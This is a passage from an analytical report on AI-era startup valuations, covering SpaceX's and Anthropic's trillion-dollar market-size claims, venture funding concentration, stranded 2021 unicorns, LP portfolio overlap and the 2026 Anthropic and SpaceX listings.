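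In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources rather than Altman, reported that he was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's production of AI chips. The higher figure was about 13 times all chip makers' combined sales in 2023. It covered spending by many companies and governments over several years, so it was not an estimate of what OpenAI would be worth. OpenAI's July 2026 plan to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by 2030 is about an eighth of the $7 trillion.

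SpaceX put a figure on its own market in the prospectus it filed in May 2026. It wrote that it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history." A total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured all of the market it says it could serve. SpaceX put its TAM at $28.5 trillion, leaving out China and Russia. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, gives the parts:

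| Market | Yearly revenue ($ billion) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 370 | 1% |
| Satellite internet and mobile | 1,600 | 6% |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | 760 | 3% |
| Digital advertising | 600 | 2% |
| AI applications for businesses | 22,700 | 80% |

SpaceX earned $18.7 billion in 2025, 61% of it from the satellite business, which makes up 6% of the claimed market. The AI businesses make up 93% of that market, and SpaceX got most of them through its acquisition of xAI three months earlier.

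Anthropic's estimate was slightly higher. In August 2026 it was preparing to tell investors that its TAM was more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026). It reportedly based the estimate on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what companies now spend on software. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue*, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US stock index, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before, so the claimed market is more than 12 times their revenue.

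In its public documents, Anthropic has mostly written about the importance of the technology. Its listing website calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history." *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society." Musk, by contrast, directly addressed company value when he said SpaceX would be worth "more than the rest of Earth if we accomplish our goals."

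### Why a TAM is not a forecast

A TAM contains no estimate of how much of the market a company will win, or when. It is useful in a pitch because a tiny share of a huge market can justify almost any price. With a market of $30 trillion:

1. A 1% share brings in $300 billion a year.
2. If the company keeps a quarter of that as profit, it earns $75 billion.
3. If shareholders pay 20 times yearly profit, the company is worth $1.5 trillion.

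This equals Anthropic's value when it went public. In a $300 billion market, the company would have to win every customer to reach the same value. The size of the market is no evidence that the company will get even a 1% share, and $300 billion is 65 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Rival companies also count the same customers. Anthropic's market and the AI part of SpaceX's add up to $56.5 trillion, nearly half of the roughly $120 trillion the world produces in a year. OpenAI and Google want to sell to the same businesses, so adding them would not make the market larger.

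Valuing AI's market at what people now earn for the work can also overstate it, because competition between AI companies lowers prices. Suppose a law firm pays $100,000 a year for research that an AI system can do for $2,000 of computing. A single seller could charge close to $100,000. If several companies offer systems of similar quality, they undercut each other, and the price might settle at $5,000. The law firm and its clients would keep the other $95,000, and the market would be a twentieth of the original estimate. Clients would probably order more research at the lower price, but they would need to order 20 times as much to make up the difference.

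Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, made a similar point to Nolan, saying that industry-specific models built on cheap open-source systems could cut into Anthropic's share. He expected professional investors to treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement and make their own cash-flow forecasts, but thought individual investors were more likely to take it at face value. Individual investors were also an intended audience, since Anthropic planned to sell them 20% of the shares in its offering, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the share sale (Parekh, 2026).

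Anthropic reportedly expected yearly revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, about 0.65% of the claimed market. The company expected to reach this by 2028 according to Gizmodo, or by the end of the decade according to Nolan.

*SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by capefearadvisors, examines each part of the market SpaceX claims and estimates what winning a small, realistic share would cost at the industry's usual rate of investment. The estimate is several times the combined total of what SpaceX was raising in its listing and what it had already committed to spend.

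### What investors have paid

OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations show how quickly prices rose. Growth per month is an average over the whole months since the previous entry:

| Company and date | Valuation ($ billion) | Months since previous | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2023 | 29 | | |
| OpenAI, February 2024 | 86 | 13 | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 157 | 8 | 8% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 300 | 6 | 11% |
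| OpenAI, October 2025 | 500 | 6 | 9% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 6 | 9% |
| Anthropic, May 2023 | 4.1 | | |
| Anthropic, February 2024 | 18.4 | 9 | 18% |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 61.5 | 13 | 10% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 183 | 6 | 20% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 5 | 16% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 965 | 3 | 36% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing) | 1,500 | 6 | 8% |

OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled each year, doubling about every eight months. Anthropic's grew more than sixfold a year up to May 2026, doubling in under five months. Neither rate can last. Two more years at OpenAI's rate would bring its valuation to about $7 trillion.

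These figures overstate how much an early investor gained, because a post-money valuation includes the new money. OpenAI's post-money valuation rose by about 70% in the six months to March 2026, from $500 billion to $852 billion, but $122 billion of the increase was money that investors had just paid or promised. The price per share rose by about 46%. Stanford and colleagues put the increase in Anthropic's May round at 157%, comparing its pre-money valuation of $900 billion with its pre-money valuation of $350 billion three months earlier. But investors had added $30 billion in February, so someone who bought shares then gained about 137%.

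The post-money valuation usually reflects the highest price in a round, and some investors in the same round may pay less. New money explains only a small part of the growth in valuations. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion, or 13% of its valuation, and OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion, or 21% of its valuation.

Anthropic's valuation has risen enormously, but its revenue has risen faster, so enthusiasm doesn't explain all of the increase. According to Parekh, its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Its valuation was about 450 times the previous year's revenue in early 2024, 160 times in early 2025 and 83 times in early 2026. Fortune also reported "rabid" competition for Anthropic's existing shares and less demand for OpenAI's.

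By the summer of 2026, investors were discussing an Anthropic listing at $2 trillion. By October, the expected valuation had fallen to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), and the price range that Anthropic set in November valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave $1.02 trillion for the same price per share. The higher figure is fully diluted, meaning that it also counts shares that will exist if holders of options and similar rights use them. Private rounds usually count shares this way too, so May's $965 billion is best compared with the fully diluted valuation at the final price, which was $1.5 trillion. Both ways of counting put Anthropic above $1 trillion, and no company had gone public on a US exchange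 above that value before 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

### Billions before a product

OpenAI and Anthropic both had large and growing sales by the time investors valued them at more than $100 billion. Some newer companies have reached valuations in the billions without a product.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company announced that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Investors valued it at $5 billion three months later and at $32 billion in April 2025. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. The company released its first product, a tool for customizing AI models, that October. In the spring of 2026, Core Automation,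 founded by another former OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, was seeking a $4 billion valuation six weeks after it was founded, according to a Slidebean newsletter.

Investors in such companies are paying for a team and a small chance of an enormous result. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of $1 trillion in seven years supports a price of $7 billion. On the same assumptions, at a price of $4 billion, investors must believe the chance is about 3%. At $32 billion, they must believe it is 23%, or hope for much more than $1 trillion.

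They may believe somewhat less than that, because they can get part of their money back if things go badly. Thinking Machines Lab's $12 billion valuation included $2 billion of new cash. If the investors' preferred shares entitle them to be repaid first, as is common, a sale for a few billion dollars could return most or all of their investment. A rival might well pay that for a team of well-known researchers.

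High prices have also spread beyond famous founders. The median pre-money valuation of US companies more than doubled at the latest stages between 2025 and the first half of 2026, in the figures of Stanford and colleagues:

| Round | 2025 ($ million) | First half of 2026 ($ million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 48.5 | 64.0 | 32% |
| Series B | 141.5 | 188.3 | 33% |
| Series C | 296.0 | 546.0 | 84% |
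| Series D and later | 850.0 | 2,031.4 | 139% |

A median doesn't move when one giant company becomes more expensive, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't have produced this increase directly, but they may have done so indirectly. Stanford and colleagues argue that hopes of fast growth in AI raise the largest valuations, which investors then use as a benchmark when pricing other companies. They contrast this with 2021, when low interest rates and plentiful money pushed up prices across the market.

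Part of the increase may come from a change in which companies raise money. A struggling company that cannot find investors has no new valuation, so it isn't counted in the median. If fewer ordinary companies reached Series D in 2026, the median would rise even if investors valued each company as before. The larger increase at later stages fits both this explanation and the possibility that investors valued individual companies more highly.

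### Is this new?

Uber, the ride-hailing company, cited a market of $6 trillion when it went public in 2019. It had counted the value of all the miles that people travel by car and public transport, as Nolan recounts, and some analysts dismissed the result as marketing. The office-rental company WeWork claimed about $3 trillion in its prospectus that same year. In the table, the valuations for Uber and WeWork are from private investors in 2018 and early 2019, and those for SpaceX and Anthropic are from their listings:

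| Company | Claimed market ($ trillion) | Revenue in the year before ($ billion) | Market ÷ revenue | Valuation ($ billion) | Valuation ÷ market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2019 | 6 | 11.3 | 530 | 76 | 1.3% |
| WeWork, 2019 | 3 | 1.8 | 1,700 | 47 | 1.6% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | 28.5 | 18.7 | 1,500 | 1,770 | 6.2% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 30 | 4.6 | 6,500 | 1,500 | 5.0% |

Companies were exaggerating their markets before the AI boom. Relative to its revenue, WeWork claimed a bigger market than SpaceX did. Anthropic has the highest ratio of claimed market to revenue, but that ratio uses its 2025 revenue, which was badly out of date because sales were growing so fast. At its July 2026 sales rate, the ratio was about 460, lower than Uber's.

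Investors' response has changed more. In 2019 they paid one to two cents per dollar of yearly revenue in the claimed market, and in 2026 they paid five or six. WeWork's listing collapsed within weeks after it published its prospectus, and the company went bankrupt in 2023. Public investors accepted valuations of more than $1 trillion each for SpaceX and Anthropic.

Companies have also changed what they count when they estimate their markets, from journeys at Uber to work at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* argues that each company in this sequence stretched the definition of its market until the number no longer constrained anything. A company that counts work has little room left to expand its claim, since $30 trillion is a quarter of world output, or about half of all wages if wages make up about half of output.

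Some of the growth in hoped-for sizes simply follows the growth of the stock market. One way to correct for this is to compare each hope with the largest listed company of the time:

| Date | Hoped-for size | Largest listed company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | $1 billion, a unicorn | Apple, about $470 billion | 0.2% |
| November 2013 | $100 billion, a company like Facebook | Apple, about $470 billion | 21% |
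| August 2018 | $76 billion, Uber's valuation | Apple, $1 trillion | 8% |
| May 2024 | $1 trillion, for OpenAI | Microsoft, about $3 trillion | 33% |
| October 2025 | $1 trillion, for a startup | Nvidia, $5 trillion | 20% |
| August 2026 | $2 trillion, for Anthropic | Nvidia, $5 trillion in October 2025 | 40% |

The Uber row shows a price, and founders and investors presumably hoped the company would be worth more. The ratio in the last row uses the previous year's largest company, so it is too high if the largest company has grown since.

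Whether expectations have grown faster than the market depends on the starting point. A trillion-dollar company is 1,000 times the size of a billion-dollar one, while the largest listed company grew only about elevenfold over the same years. By this measure, expectations have grown roughly 90 times as much as the largest listed company. But in 2013 a unicorn was an unusually good startup, not the best imaginable one. Aileen Lee's original article already had a separate category for Facebook, which was worth more than $100 billion. Measured from Facebook's value, the highest expectations have grown between ten- and twentyfold, not much more than the largest listed company.

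The most ambitious founders have always hoped to build one of the largest companies in the world, but it is more unusual for investors to pay for that prospect as early as they do now. In August 2018, the most valuable startup was worth a thirteenth of Apple. In October 2025, when Garfinkle asked dozens of people whether a startup could be worth $1 trillion, almost all of them said yes and pointed to OpenAI, then valued at about a tenth of Nvidia. Anthropic passed $1 trillion five years after its founding.

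All these claims come from a few prominent companies, and journalists reported many of them because they were extreme. They may not reflect what ordinary founders promise. A fair test would compare the market sizes in random samples of pitch decks from each year, including decks from companies that failed to raise money. Company valuations are better documented, and one broader measure of them has also risen steeply. Talia Goldberg of the venture firm Bessemer told Garfinkle that the total value of the companies on its Cloud 100 list, a ranking of private cloud companies, had grown tenfold in a decade. That is about 26% a year, far below OpenAI's pace.

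### Why founders claim more

Large funds need their investments to become very large companies, so a founder who describes a $10 billion outcome may lose their interest however likely that outcome is. A founder can also gain by exaggerating because others do. Suppose investors assume that every founder overstates their company's possible size tenfold. A founder who expects $10 billion and says so will seem to expect $1 billion, and has to say $100 billion to be understood correctly. If everyone adjusts like this, the numbers in pitches rise even though founders' expectations haven't changed. Rising claims are therefore weak evidence that founders have become more optimistic.

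Hiring also pushes founders to promise larger companies. Startups pay employees partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Options are worth something only if the company becomes more valuable, so a high valuation today makes a new employee's possible gain look smaller. In *For AI startups, a billion-dollar dilemma* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2024), Matthew Schulman, who runs the pay-data company Pave, used OpenAI as an example. OpenAI was worth about $90 billion at the time, so for its shares to grow tenfold it would have to reach something like $1 trillion, which he said was roughly the size of Amazon. He thought that was a lot to expect. Less than two years later, OpenAI's valuation was more than nine times as high.

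The equity of an OpenAI employee who joined when the company was valued at $852 billion can grow tenfold only if the company reaches $8.5 trillion, well above Nvidia's $5 trillion. Each time its valuation rises, the company has to describe a larger future to the people it wants to hire next.

Some founders respond by holding down their valuations. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman and Garfinkle that he was putting off a new round partly because a steep jump in valuation could make it harder to hire. He said every candidate asked about the valuation. May Habib of the AI company Writer also thought that too high a valuation put candidates off. The venture investor Jett Fein disagreed, because the best people look for the best companies, which have high valuations. Renen Hallak of Vast Data, then valued at over $9 billion, saw no problem as long as the business grew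 faster than its valuation. His company also let employees sell some of their shares at the new price, so they could benefit without waiting for a listing. The interviews are few, and the people interviewed had a company or a fund to promote, but they show that founders consider how a valuation affects recruits.

Founders can also use large claims for kingmaking, because customers and suppliers are likely to offer better contracts to a company they believe will be enormous.

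### Stretching recurring revenue

Startups also have ways to enlarge the revenue they already have. The usual measure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions that customers are currently paying for. Accounting rules don't define it, so companies have a good deal of freedom in what they include. Take an invented startup with 100 customers, each paying $1,000 a month under a yearly contract:

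| What the startup counts | ARR |
|---|---|
| The 100 subscriptions | $1.2 million |
| Also $50,000 of one-time setup fees from its best month, multiplied by 12 | $1.8 million |
| Also $600,000 a year of signed contracts that start next year | $2.4 million |
| Also 50 free trials, as if every user will pay $1,000 a month | $3.0 million |

If investors pay 50 times ARR, using the broadest definition of ARR raises the startup's valuation from $60 million to $150 million with no new customers. Sales through another company's marketplace can also be counted in different ways. When a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, the startup may report either $100 or $80, so comparing two companies that choose differently is misleading.

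A related measure, the annualized run rate, multiplies the latest month's revenue by 12. For a growing company it is always higher than the revenue of the past year. If revenue grows at a steady rate and is G times as high at the end of the year as at the start, then:

Run rate at year's end ÷ revenue for the year = G × ln(G) ÷ (G − 1)

Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was roughly $9 billion, according to Nolan, and its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. Fast growth alone can account for the gap, because a company that grows fivefold in a year ends it with a run rate about twice that year's revenue.

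A run rate can mislead when people treat it as a prediction. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to more than $65 billion at the end of July, or about 18% a month. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion and growth had continued at that rate, third-quarter revenue would have been around $19.3 billion, but Anthropic reported $17.0 billion. Most of this revenue also wasn't recurring in the strict sense, since Anthropic's sales come mainly from businesses that pay by use.

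## What concentration does to other startups and investors

Giant AI rounds have sharply reduced other US startups' share of venture money, but the amount those startups raise has hardly changed. It is harder to tell whether they would have raised more without the giant rounds.

### Share and amount

Rounds under $100 million made up 43.8% of US deal value in 2024 and only 12.5% in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Multiplying each share by the total gives the amount in dollars, and halving the full-year figures makes the periods comparable:

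| Period | All deals ($ billion) | Share of rounds under $100 million | Amount ($ billion) | Amount per half-year | Megadeals per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 215.2 | 43.8% | 94.3 | 47.1 | 60.5 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 33.1% | 105.7 | 52.8 | 106.8 |
| 2026, first half | 412.7 | 12.5% | 51.4 | 51.4 | 361.3 |

The smaller rounds brought in 3% less per half-year than in 2025 but 9% more than in 2024, while megadeals grew sixfold in two years. Even if the smaller rounds had kept their 2025 pace, their share would have fallen to 12.8%, so almost all of the drop comes from the growth of megadeals.

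The fixed $100 million cutoff also makes funding for smaller rounds look weaker than it is. The median round at Series D or later grew from $100 million in 2025 to $150 million in the first half of 2026. A company that would have raised $90 million a year earlier may now raise $130 million, so its funding no longer counts toward the total for smaller rounds.

Sorting by industry gives a similar result. US companies without PitchBook's AI label raised $110.2 billion in 2025 and $56.8 billion in the first half of 2026, which is 3% above the 2025 half-year average. They raised about $118 billion in 2019, before several years of inflation. Part of the decline since 2019 comes from the AI label, which now covers more companies that make ordinary software.

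### Would other startups have raised more?

NVCA describes 2025 as two markets. In the AI market, corporations and sovereign wealth funds pay for a few very large rounds. Outside the megadeals, about 14,865 deals raised $105 billion, a level NVCA compares to 2019 or early 2020. On this view, the very large rounds take little money from other startups, because Amazon and Nvidia would not otherwise have spread their billions over thousands of small companies. NVCA also estimates that about 30% of AI capital in 2025 involved circular financing by cloud companies.

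Critics think the giant rounds harm other startups. PYMNTS's *AI Soaks Up Record VC Dollars, Leaving Other Industries on the Sidelines* raises the concern that investors writing bigger checks to fewer firms could crowd out the next generation of founders, and cites Bloomberg reporting that AI was already drawing money away from other technology sectors. Hagar, writing for SSTI, a US nonprofit that works on regional innovation policy, worries about the smallest deals. He found only 96 US deals between $500,000 and $1 million in one quarter, the fewest since early 2011. If fewer companies get their first few million dollars, later investors will eventually have fewer to choose from. But some of these deals may have disappeared only because the same kind of startup now raises more.

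The flat total for smaller rounds does not settle the argument, because they might otherwise have grown in such a strong market. Megadeals raised about $254 billion more in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025. If just a tenth of that increase had gone to smaller rounds, they would have raised about $77 billion, 50% more than they did.

The signs that capital is being diverted from other startups are clearest among older companies. Crossover investors are asset managers, hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds that buy private shares as well as public ones, usually shortly before a company lists. In the first half of 2026 they joined deals worth $325.1 billion, more than double the total for 2025, but the number of deals they joined was the lowest since 2019. PitchBook and NVCA write that this has hurt growth-stage companies that used to rely on them.

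Corporate investors joined 1,072 deals, half their 2021 pace. PitchBook and NVCA attribute this to many corporations keeping cash to cover their own rising AI costs, so some of the money corporations spend on AI might otherwise have gone to ordinary startups. Lenders also made only 280 loans to venture-backed companies, compared with 1,119 in all of 2025. But that market had been shrinking since 2022, and it lost a major lender when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

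New companies are doing better. An estimated 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the year's total would pass 10,000 for the first time. In PitchBook and NVCA's first-quarter report, J.P. Morgan called first financings "steady but relatively subdued," so the strength is either recent or partly due to PitchBook's estimate, which includes deals the firm expects to learn of later.

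Kyle Stanford of PitchBook told Fortune (2026) that AI companies made up a majority of first financings in 2025, and that dealmaking outside AI was not reaching new highs. Among companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% of the AI companies had raised a second by mid-2026, compared with 6.9% of the others.

The same shift is visible within single industries. In the third quarter of 2026, cybersecurity seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row, and AI security startups took more than a third of them (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*).

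### The rest of the world

Global figures support critics of this concentration more strongly than US figures do. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Megadeals Fuel Venture Capital Rebound* (2025), an analysis by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted 3.8% fewer deals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, although their total value rose by almost 45%. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a much larger decline in deals for the first nine months of 2026.

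The 3.8% decline is weak evidence because about 19% of WIPO's deals for that quarter were estimates of deals not yet reported, and a modest error in the estimate could erase it. The longer decline is clearer. Quarterly deals fell from about 17,000 in early 2022 to 12,000 in early 2024 and 9,400 in the third quarter of 2025. But about two thirds of that drop had happened by early 2024, before the largest AI rounds.

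Venture investment outside Northern America (the US and Canada) fell in dollars as well as in share. WIPO projected $490 billion of deals for 2025, 25% more than in 2024, but the share outside Northern America fell from 43% to just over 30%. Those figures imply a drop from roughly $169 billion to $150 billion. Asia's share fell from 22% to 13%, or from about $86 billion to $64 billion.

Competition from American AI companies is only one possible reason for the decline. The US has also tightened its restrictions on investment abroad, and investors may have had other reasons to avoid particular Asian markets. Funding has since recovered in Europe, where startups had their best quarter in four years in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026). Crunchbase data reposted by CryptoRank (2026) show that funding grew worldwide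 at every stage in the first quarter, so the extra money reached some young companies too.

Distance from the main investors matters within the US as well. In the first half of 2026, companies outside the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston made slightly more than half of all deals but received 13% of the money.

### How to identify crowding out

Crowding out means that a startup raises less money, or none, because a giant round used up money it would otherwise have received. Funding totals cannot show this, because other things changed at the same time. For example, since 2022 LPs have paid $169 billion more into venture funds than they have received back, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*. That shortfall would have reduced the money for new startups even without OpenAI.

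A better test would match non-AI startups by age, industry and revenue, then compare those whose existing investors joined a giant round with those whose investors did not. If the first group then had more trouble raising money, and had not been doing worse beforehand, the giant rounds would be a likely cause. None of the work cited here has made this comparison.

Valuations offer a partial check on whether capital or good founders are scarce outside AI. If capital is scarce, non-AI startups should raise less money at lower valuations. If fewer good founders are starting non-AI companies, investors should compete for those that remain, which keeps valuations up. The median non-AI company that raised money in 2026 was valued at 1.6 times its previous round, up from 1.4 times in 2025. This does not look like a shortage of capital, but the figure leaves out every company that failed to raise.

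Valuations can also fall because AI threatens a company's business. J.P. Morgan noted that the valuations of listed software companies, relative to their earnings or sales, reached ten-year lows in early 2026 as investors worried that AI would replace the companies' products. Those companies do not depend on venture funds, so at least part of the difficulty for private software companies probably comes from competition with AI rather than from venture capital going to OpenAI.

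### The startups of 2021

The companies in the weakest position raised money at the peak of the last boom. Stock market listings were common in 2021, but many startups chose another private round, which was easy to get and probably valued them more highly than a listing would have. At the end of 2025, 41% of US unicorns had not raised money since at least 2022, according to PitchBook and NVCA. That is around 350 of about 860 companies.

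Their old valuations no longer mean much. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, gives PitchBook's figures for Forge, a marketplace for existing private shares:

| Year of the company's last round | Median discount to that round's price |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 59.1% |
| 2022 | 54.1% |
| 2025 | 4.7% |
| 2026 | none |

A company valued at $2 billion in 2021 would trade at about $818 million with the median discount. Its value would have to grow 2.4-fold to return to $2 billion, which would take about five years at 20% a year.

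PitchBook attributes the discounts to buyers lacking a recent reference price and usually having limited rights to information about the company. Nobody has matched the companies by revenue, so the discounts don't support Dina's conclusion that two businesses with the same revenue get different prices only because of the year of their last round. Startups that did well after 2021 mostly raised again and moved into a later row of the table, so those left in the 2021 row are probably weaker on average.

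The sale of the payments company Brex suggests that the discounts are realistic for at least some companies. Investors valued Brex at $12.3 billion in January 2022, and Capital One agreed to buy it in 2026 for about $5.2 billion, 58% less.

Employees can lose more than the headline discount. Suppose the last investor paid $300 million for 15% of the $2 billion company and has the right to get that money back first. If the company sells for $818 million, 15% is worth only $123 million, so the investor takes the $300 million instead. The other shareholders divide the remaining $518 million. An employee with 0.1% of the company, worth $2 million on paper in 2021, receives about $610,000, a loss of 70%.

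Companies are reluctant to accept a lower valuation, and some put it off by agreeing to special protections for new investors. J.P. Morgan reports that more startups than usual outside the favored groups are not disclosing the terms of their rounds, which often accompanies such protections or a flat or lower valuation. Few of these startups have the option of going public. NVCA estimates that only 5% of unicorns meet the usual bar, which it puts at $300 million of revenue and a growth rate and profit margin that add up to at least 40%.

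Low interest rates produced the 2021 prices, so giant AI rounds did not cause the original problem. But they may make it harder to solve, because the crossover investors who once bought into such companies now concentrate on AI. Some of the stranded companies are sound businesses. Rick Zullo of the venture firm Equal Ventures said in an interview in PitchBook and NVCA's second-quarter report that growing companies with positive cash flow but no fashionable story "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios."

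### When LPs own the same company several times

An LP that invests in many venture funds may be less diversified than it appears. According to S&P Global (2026), Andreessen Horowitz joined 12 AI rounds of $1 billion or more between January 2025 and March 2026, while Sequoia joined eight and Lightspeed seven. Each firm chooses its investments without regard to what its LPs already own through the others. Darius Craton of the adviser Raymond James told S&P Global that an LP expecting 10% of its money to be in one investment may end up with 15% or 20%.

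A hypothetical pension fund has $10 billion and has put $1 billion of it into four venture funds. Funds A and B each hold 15% of their money in OpenAI and 15% in Anthropic. Fund C holds 10% in each, and fund D holds neither.

| Held through | Amount ($ million) | In OpenAI and Anthropic ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund A | 250 | 75 |
| Venture fund B | 250 | 75 |
| Venture fund C | 250 | 50 |
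| Venture fund D | 250 | 0 |
| Stock index funds | 5,000 | 125 |
| Bonds and property | 4,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 325 |

The index funds' $125 million includes $100 million of listed Anthropic shares and $25 million held indirectly through Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Index funds can now buy newly listed shares sooner because recent rule changes let companies join stock indexes more quickly after listing.

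Two companies make up a fifth of this pension fund's venture investments. If both lose half their value, those investments fall by 10%, but the whole pension fund loses only $163 million, or 1.6%. An endowment with 30% of its money in the same four funds would lose at least 3%.

A wider fall in AI would be much worse. Suppose the pension fund also has $300 million in other AI startups and $1.5 billion in listed chip and cloud companies, and these fall by 40% at the same time. The total loss rises to about $880 million, or 8.8%, and three quarters of it comes from listed shares. An LP that only checked whether its venture funds held the same companies would miss most of this risk. It would have to add up all its holdings that depend on continued AI spending, including listed shares.

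Craton advises LPs to track overlaps through their managers' quarterly reports and to ask why two managers value the same company differently. Kirsten Morin of the investment firm HighVista Strategies takes a more favorable view of overlap, because the leading companies are the most likely to go public or find a buyer. Overlap helps when a few companies produce most of the returns, because an LP with several funds is less likely to miss them. This protects the LP from choosing the wrong manager, but the LP can still overpay for AI as a whole.

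PitchBook and NVCA warn that venture capital's reliance on a single theme could lead to a broad correction if AI disappoints. Limited partners with large losses would have less to commit to any venture fund, so even startups with no connection to AI could lose funding.

### Efficiency and competition policy

The economic case for concentration is that some projects are worthless at a small scale. Dividing OpenAI's $122 billion equally among the roughly 4,600 US venture deals of the first quarter of 2026 would have added about $27 million to each, too little to train a frontier model. Other startups benefit from the resulting models. PitchBook and NVCA note that AI coding tools and ready-made models lower the cost of building a product, which helps explain why so many new companies are starting even though the money for smaller rounds has not grown.

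Other AI startups depend on a few suppliers, some of which compete with them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for AI developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lack. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided that none qualified for a full investigation under its merger rules.

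A few companies can receive most of the funding without any of them having a monopoly over customers. Dominguez cites figures from the business payments company Ramp for September 2026, when 55.9% of businesses paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 84.4%, so at least 28.5% of businesses, or about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both. Customers who already use two suppliers can easily move work between them. The figures are weaker evidence about whether a third company could enter the market.

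Acquisitions may become the more pressing issue. AI startups bought 195 other startups from January to early October 2026, Dina reported, and SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Cursor, a four-year-old maker of coding software. Buying a young company can remove a future rival. *Kill Zone* (2020), by Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, found that venture funding for similar startups fell in the years after Google or Facebook made a large acquisition, which suggests that investors avoid areas a dominant company has entered. But selling at a good price can also encourage founders and investors to try again.

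PitchBook and NVCA report that US merger enforcement has been getting lighter, and PitchBook's outlook describes this as good news for startups that need a buyer. Stricter merger control might keep more independent competitors in AI, but it would also close one of the few exits left to startups from 2021.

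## What listings and revenue say about the expectations

Two of the companies that raised the most venture capital went public in 2026. SpaceX, which by then included xAI, listed in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and Anthropic followed on November 19 at $1.5 trillion. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy or sell their shares, and both companies have had to publish their accounts.

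### Two record listings

SpaceX initially sold $75 billion of shares, almost three times the $25.6 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. The banks handling the sale had an option to buy more, which brought the total to $85.7 billion. SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). About a month later its shares fell below the offer price, but by the day of Anthropic's listing SpaceX was worth around $1.95 trillion.

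Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Dina, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). It eventually offered 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. The company sold about 956 million of them and existing shareholders sold the rest (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). Including the $26 billion of shares that Google, Nvidia and other suppliers bought privately, Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees. That would cover roughly 18 months of computing at the rate it has committed to pay over the next year. The underwriters later exercised their option to buy more shares, which raised the public sale to $93.5 billion.

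Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they fell as low as $75.61 on November 24 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price. They then recovered quickly, gaining almost 16% on November 30 alone. On December 3 they rose 8.3% to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a closing price of $119.68, but it was published before trading ended that day, so the final figure may differ slightly.

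### Why the reported valuations differ

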